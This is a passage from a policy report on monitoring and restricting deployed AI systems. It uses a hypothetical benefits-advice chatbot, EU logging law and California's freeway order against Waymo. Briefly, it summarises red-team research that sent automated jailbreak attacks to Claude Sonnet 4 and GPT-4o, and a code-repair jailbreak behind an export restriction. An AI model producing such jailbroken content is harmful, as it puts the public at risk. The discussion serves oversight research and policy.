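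*No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* proposes a *Verifiable Record of AI Output*, which an independent body would keep. Before an AI system releases an output, it declares the purpose, the recipient, the rules that apply and the facts that justify the output. The independent body checks that the declaration fits the rules and writes it to a tamper-resistant ledger with the output's hash. The system can release the output only after this step. Auditors later pick outputs without warning and compare them with the operator's declarations.

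The proposal separates two ways a declaration can be false. An operator might declare true facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them, which an auditor can catch by rerunning the calculation on a fixed, public program. Or the declared facts might be false, in which case the auditor has to consult someone else's records. In the paper's example, an AI system searches public cameras for a missing child and declares that a court has authorised the search, so the auditor checks with the court.

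Because auditors would look at only a sample, the proposal relies on severe penalties. If auditors check one output in 1,000, the fine for a false declaration has to be more than 1,000 times what the operator gains from it. Such fines could work against deliberate lies, but less well against mistakes. The proposal would be more lenient about mistakes if the operator had followed the rules for checking its facts.

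The bigger difficulty is that the rules have to be precise enough for a machine to apply. A machine could apply "may not open a claimant's file", but judging whether a system had broken the rule "must not leave a tenant with materially wrong advice" takes two advisers and a set of regulations. The proposal uses a language model to turn ordinary language into terms the rules can handle. The paper reports no trial of this approach and acknowledges that the language model and the AI system it checks could share a bias and give the same wrong answer.

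A third possibility is to *record at an enforcement point*, a checkpoint that every action must pass. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation and checking each of its acts, as it happens, against legal instruments that a computer can apply. Such a checkpoint is a good place to keep the log because it handles every request, including those it refuses, before the agent acts. If the assistant tried to open a claimant's file, the checkpoint would block and record the attempt, so the agency would learn of the fault without any harm being done.

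The record is complete only if nothing can bypass the checkpoint. The checkpoint is also better suited to checking actions than words, because it can detect a forbidden booking far more easily than a wrong explanation of the lodger rule. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

The agency could combine these methods. It could keep its test results in OSCAL files, including the uncertainty certificate that Sokolov and colleagues propose, pass bookings through a checkpoint, and send the audit office one daily root for both. A recorder that approves every answer before a tenant sees it would be excessive for a chatbot that can't change a claim.

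### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee it in use. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides that give August 2026 predate the amending regulation that postponed the requirement. According to the law firm Cooley, that regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

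The periods for keeping records differ widely:

- Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*.
- Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.
- Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

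Both log periods can be longer if other laws require it. They are part of the rules for high-risk systems, so they follow the same postponed timetable.

An auditor in the second year could therefore find a complete description of the system but no records of its conversations. Six months of records wouldn't cover the assistant's twelve-month approval. A tenant who lost money through bad advice in January might not reach a tribunal until the following winter.

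The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute points out, there is no specific guidance on which data to record. Technical standards should eventually help, but their delay was one reason for postponing the rules, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

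Article 12 requires logs but not tamper evidence, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note. A provider could satisfy it with a file that any of its engineers can edit. The benefits assistant may also fall outside these rules, so the agency's contract with the supplier should specify the log's contents, the retention periods and the outside root.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A permanent record of what tenants say about their incomes, lodgers and debts could harm them if it leaked. It also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data that an organisation no longer needs, because deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log would show up as tampering.

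The usual solution is to store the conversations elsewhere and keep only their hashes in the log. The agency can then delete a conversation without changing the tree. It should add a long random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short conversation and check each guess against the hash. Once the agency has deleted both the conversation and its random number, the hash left in the log reveals nothing about the tenant. Until then, the hash can be linked to a person's conversation, so the agency should also protect the log as personal data.

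After deletion, though, an auditor can confirm only that a conversation existed. The agency could delete most conversations after six months but keep the 2,000 that advisers sampled each month, and any that led to a complaint, until the time for appeals has passed. Tenants should know this before they start typing. The legal limits may change, because proposed amendments to the EU's general data protection law are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

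The Verifiable Record proposal would reduce the need for people to read private material. Its checking program may read anything but can release only its verdict. An auditor would still have to read some conversations to check whether the verdicts are right.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. The supplier can log the hash of its filter rules on the day it changes them and show the rules only to the auditor, perhaps in a secure room. An inclusion proof for one entry reveals nothing about its neighbours except their hashes. The remaining risk is that the supplier later refuses to open a sealed file or goes out of business. Under the AI Act, each member state decides how documentation stays available after a provider goes bankrupt. The agency can avoid the problem by having the supplier deposit an encrypted copy with an outside party, with instructions on who may open it and when.

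Storing a text chatbot's conversations is cheap. If each conversation takes 50 kilobytes, including the benefit rules that the assistant looked up, a month's conversations need 10 gigabytes. Ten years' worth need 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The hashes of individual conversations add 6.4 megabytes a month. Keeping a working copy of every model version could take far more space than the conversations, and a company that had to store video from thousands of cars would pay much more.

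Staff time is likely to cost the agency more than disks. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The agency can test its own records once a year by choosing an old verdict at random and asking someone who had no part in it to reproduce it from the records alone. If that person can't derive the 12 errors and the 0.97% bound from the raw conversations, an auditor won't be able to either.

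## Acting on the results

At the end of April, the agency's advisers read their usual 500 English conversations and find eight that left a tenant with materially wrong advice. The alarm level is seven, so someone now has to decide whether tenants can keep using the assistant. Most of that decision should already be in writing, because an official who has to work out a response that week will be arguing with the supplier while thousands of tenants a day keep asking the assistant for advice.

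### Triggers and graded responses

Konrad and colleagues count a deployment as ready for revocation only if it has documented thresholds, a list of incidents that trigger action, a named decision-maker, and a measured time from breach to action. None of the five fields they rated scored high on this component. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, requires a bias audit but sets no condition for withdrawing a tool if a disparity persists after the audit.

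The agency also needs responses of varying severity, because an official who can only shut the assistant down will hesitate to do so. The agency can *investigate* while the assistant keeps running, *narrow the scope* by removing one subject or group of users, *suspend* the assistant until someone shows that a repair works, or *withdraw* the assistant and end its approval.

California's rules for driverless cars include a ladder like this. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limit the number of cars, the area, the road types or the hours, or require a test driver on board. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice, and a manufacturer that objects within ten days gets a hearing before the order takes effect. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", the restriction applies at once. The manufacturer then has five days to ask for a hearing,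 which must follow within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

The appeal is less impressive, because the DMV's director or a member of the department's staff hears it. The benefits agency should send its supplier's appeals to someone outside the agency, on the same timetable.

The agency's triggers could look like this:

| What happens | Response | Who decides, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
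| 7 or more errors in the monthly 500 | Investigate: advisers read 2,000 more conversations | Head of advice; reading finished in five working days |
| At least half of those errors share a cause | Narrow: the assistant hands that subject to advisers | Named official; one working day |
| One confirmed case of advice to stop paying rent | Narrow: rent disputes go to advisers | Named official; four hours |
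| 29 or more errors in 2,000, and narrowing wouldn't remove the cause | Suspend | Named official; same day |
| A model version that the supplier didn't announce | Suspend, or go back to the stored Release 1.0 | Named official; same day |
| A second breach from the same cause within a year, or falsified records | Withdraw | Chief executive; 20 working days, after hearing the supplier |

Each deadline needs a default response. If the official is on holiday or can't decide in time, the response in the table takes effect, and keeping the assistant running requires a signed reason.

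### One alarm from start to finish

Five of the eight errors in April concerned tenants with a lodger. On 1 April, staff loaded the new benefit rates into the rule index. The scope allows this if the assistant still passes the private set of 500 questions, and it did. But staff had forgotten to update the amount of a lodger's rent that the agency ignores when it works out income, and none of the 500 questions depended on that amount.

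Since more than half the errors share a cause, the official doesn't wait for the larger sample. The next working day, the assistant starts asking every tenant whether anyone pays them rent, and offers an adviser to those who say yes. The restriction covers Spanish too, because both languages use the same index. Staff rerun the 500 questions to check whether the new instruction has caused errors in other answers.

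Five advisers then spend a week reading 2,000 English conversations from April. They find 31 errors, enough to show that the assistant broke its 1% limit. It gave wrong advice to 18 of the 40 tenants with a lodger and to 13 of the other 1,960, or 0.66%. Narrowing the scope has removed the main cause, so the suspension rule doesn't apply. If 2% of all tenants have a lodger, about 1,800 of them were getting wrong advice each month because of the fault, and waiting a week for the larger sample before acting would have added roughly 420 more.

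Narrowing the scope creates its own problems. About 4,000 tenants a month now need a call. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or the work of about seven full-time advisers. If the agency can't find them, it will break its promise to call back within a working day. The restriction also raises the out-of-scope share from 4% to 6%, above the 5% limit, which would set off another alarm even though the restriction is sensible. The agency can avoid this by counting temporarily restricted conversations separately, for three months at most. Without an end date, the agency could use the exception to improve its error rate by shrinking the scope.

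Staff correct the figure in an afternoon, but the official shouldn't lift the restriction on their word, since they also thought the index was right on 1 April. *Recommissioning* means testing the repaired system before it returns to full service. The assessor runs 300 new conversations about lodgers and finds nine errors, or 3%, with a one-sided upper bound of about 5.2%. In May, the advisers find 11 errors in 2,000 conversations without lodgers. Added to April's 13, that makes 24 in 3,960, with an upper bound of about 0.85%. Even if both rates are at their upper bounds, the overall rate is:

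0.98 × 0.85% + 0.02 × 5.2% ≈ 0.94%

This is within the limit, so the restriction ends for English. It stays in place for Spanish until Spanish has its own test. The private set gets more questions about lodgers, including several that depend on the amount the agency ignores.

None of this helps the tenants who got wrong advice in April. The agency can't write to most of them, because it doesn't link conversations to claims without consent. It can put a notice on the chat page and accept late claims from anyone who relied on the old figure. The agency should also publish how many tenants challenged the advice, how long it took to answer them and how many won.

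### California's freeway order for Waymo

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar fault, but it came back after the repair. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that they drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved, according to CPUC (2026).

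On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard and noted that the Route 101 incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

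The California DMV's order removed freeways from the operating scope of Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's rides on city streets continued, as did its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

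No injuries or collisions resulted, and Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is partly fair, because three cars making the same mistake at the same closure are closer to one event than to three in an estimate of how often the mistake happens. But three cars making the same mistake also suggests a fault in their shared software rather than a broken sensor on one car. The recurrence after a repair is even stronger evidence of a software fault. The DMV was right to act before a construction worker got hurt, and it limited the restriction to the roads where the fault had appeared.

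The return to freeways earlier in the year deserves more criticism than the ban, because whatever evidence supported the return wasn't enough. This time, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The reported conditions include no numerical threshold, and the DMV has given no timetable.

A manufacturer that wants to add a new road type generally has to drive at least 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case. To have a restriction lifted, it has to submit data on how it fixed the problem and satisfy the DMV, but the rules set no numerical threshold. A company could therefore face a clearer test for entering freeways than for returning to them after a failure.

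The DMV could count road closures rather than miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. If Waymo's cars handled 300 separate closures without entering one, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still enter ten of them, so the DMV might reasonably ask for 3,000 closures, many of them staged or simulated.

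Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that Waymo has since issued a recall over the closed lanes. Under Article 3.8, an open federal recall of the driving software is itself a reason to suspend the affected cars immediately, so the DMV may be able to take this stronger measure if needed.

### Reporting duties and powers to restrict

A regulator can only respond to incidents it knows about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, starting on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

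A report due within 72 hours gives earlier warning but will contain more guesses, since the benefits agency needed a week of reading to confirm a fairly simple fault. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would give regulators both an early warning and a more reliable account. These laws won't help the benefits agency, because wrong housing advice is nothing like the incidents they are meant to cover. The agency needs a contract clause requiring the supplier to report faults found at other customers, perhaps within three days.

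SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this a critical first step but says California still needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the report, the state also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials will sort incident reports. Without a way to sort them, a warning about a model that broke into an outside database could wait behind dozens of minor reports.

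According to the report, the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable aim for a new field, but it means a company can report an incident on time even though no one has decided what should happen next.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. It can ask the provider for information, evaluate the model, request access to do so and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. These powers roughly match the agency's ladder, but the thresholds for moving from one step to the next are harder to find. Riegler and colleagues note that the Act requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial manipulation but doesn't define in practical terms what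 counts as robust. If the Commission has to define this during a dispute, the company will say that the Commission invented the standard to fit the case.

### Findings that nobody answers

People who have the power to act on an evaluation may not use it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings in them. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, describing problems that could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for the companies to dismiss the findings as irrelevant.

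Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of these, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and found none for 154 (86%). They found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, but only one involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of significant findings for which the company didn't publicly document a response and attribute it to the finding. It may include faults that developers fixed quietly, as some have after government tests. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 77 significant findings, or 43%, would still have had no response. Nobody outside the companies can say which figure is closer to the truth, which is a good argument for the study's recommendation of formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up.

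The benefits agency can write such a procedure into its contract. The supplier would answer each finding within 20 working days, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing, and the assessor would retest any repair. The supplier may decline to fix a minor fault if it gives reasons. If it doesn't answer, the official should assume no fix is coming and apply the table on that basis.

### Thresholds that move after the result

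Raising a tolerance retroactively can also remove a breach without improving the advice tenants received. Suppose eight of April's 31 errors involved amounts that were wrong by 5% to 10%, beyond the scope's 5% tolerance. If the agency raised the tolerance to 10% in May and applied it to April, the count would fall to 23, too few to prove a breach.

An agency should be able to change a threshold that turns out to be wrong. It should apply the new threshold from the next test onward and report the current result under both the old and the new one. The dated roots it sends to the audit office show which threshold was in force when the advisers started reading.

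Developers who write their own rules have more freedom. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the radio programme Here & Now, covers an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This doesn't show that any of them did so after failing a test. But if a company changes a commitment without announcing it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it had good reasons for the change or just wanted to avoid meeting the commitment.

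### The cost of false alarms and withdrawal

Each false alarm gives the agency about 167 hours of reading. If the alarm also suspended the assistant for the week that the reading takes, it would prevent about 47,000 conversations. The agency should therefore respond to weak evidence with measures that cause little disruption if the alarm is false.

This matters more with automated graders, because they can flag many replies at once. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks each to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asking for such things as instructions for explosives. A grader built on GPT-4o marked 90 of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 (40%) as successful, but one of the researchers read all 90 replies and found no usable harmful content. The grader had often mistaken a well-organised refusal for compliance. A Claude model graded GPT-4o's replies and flagged 137, of which 103 were harmful.

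The zero depends on one person's reading, and the researchers didn't log the individual decisions. Two other automated graders, using a looser standard, put Claude's rate at about 5% and 12%, but GPT-4o's at over 40%. A regulator who restricted both models based on the first grader's scores would have treated two very different results as roughly the same problem.

The same paper describes a restriction imposed without an agreed threshold. In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all its customers to comply. Anthropic said the directive was prompted by a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without one. The government lifted the directive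 on 30 June after its own researchers had tested the safeguards, on conditions that included reporting malicious activity.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and others had no shared scale they could use to contradict it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to what public tools can already do. This comparison with existing tools is sensible, but a regulator that adopts the scale should have someone other than a developer set the level that triggers a restriction.

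Restricting a model can also miss the source of the problem. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and the system found all nine weaknesses planted in a piece of software. Without the hand-built tools around it, the model found none that a crash test could confirm. Anyone narrowing a scope needs to know which component caused the problem, as the agency did once it had traced its errors to the rule index.

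A service can still be useful when it exceeds its error limit, because people turn to other sources when it closes. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises to 1.2% with no single cause, so that about 560 conversations a week give a tenant wrong advice. If the agency suspended the assistant and half of the tenants who use it asked a general chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, about 1,170 would get wrong advice instead. At these rates, suspension reduces the number of wrong answers only if the assistant's own error rate is above 2.5%. This calculation leaves out tenants who give up and miss a claim.

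Waymo could make a similar argument from its low rate of injury crashes, since some of its freeway passengers will now ride with human drivers. But that rate covers all its driverless miles, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. Even if passengers are safer in Waymo's cars, that doesn't settle how much risk road workers should bear.

A supplier that has just failed a test can also benefit from this argument, because no breach will ever have a consequence if the alternative always seems worse. The agency can keep the penalty separate from the decision to suspend the assistant by cutting the supplier's fee as soon as the advisers confirm a breach. Before launch, when nobody has a failure to excuse, it should also measure the error rates of its phone line and the popular chatbots and use them to set the suspension level.
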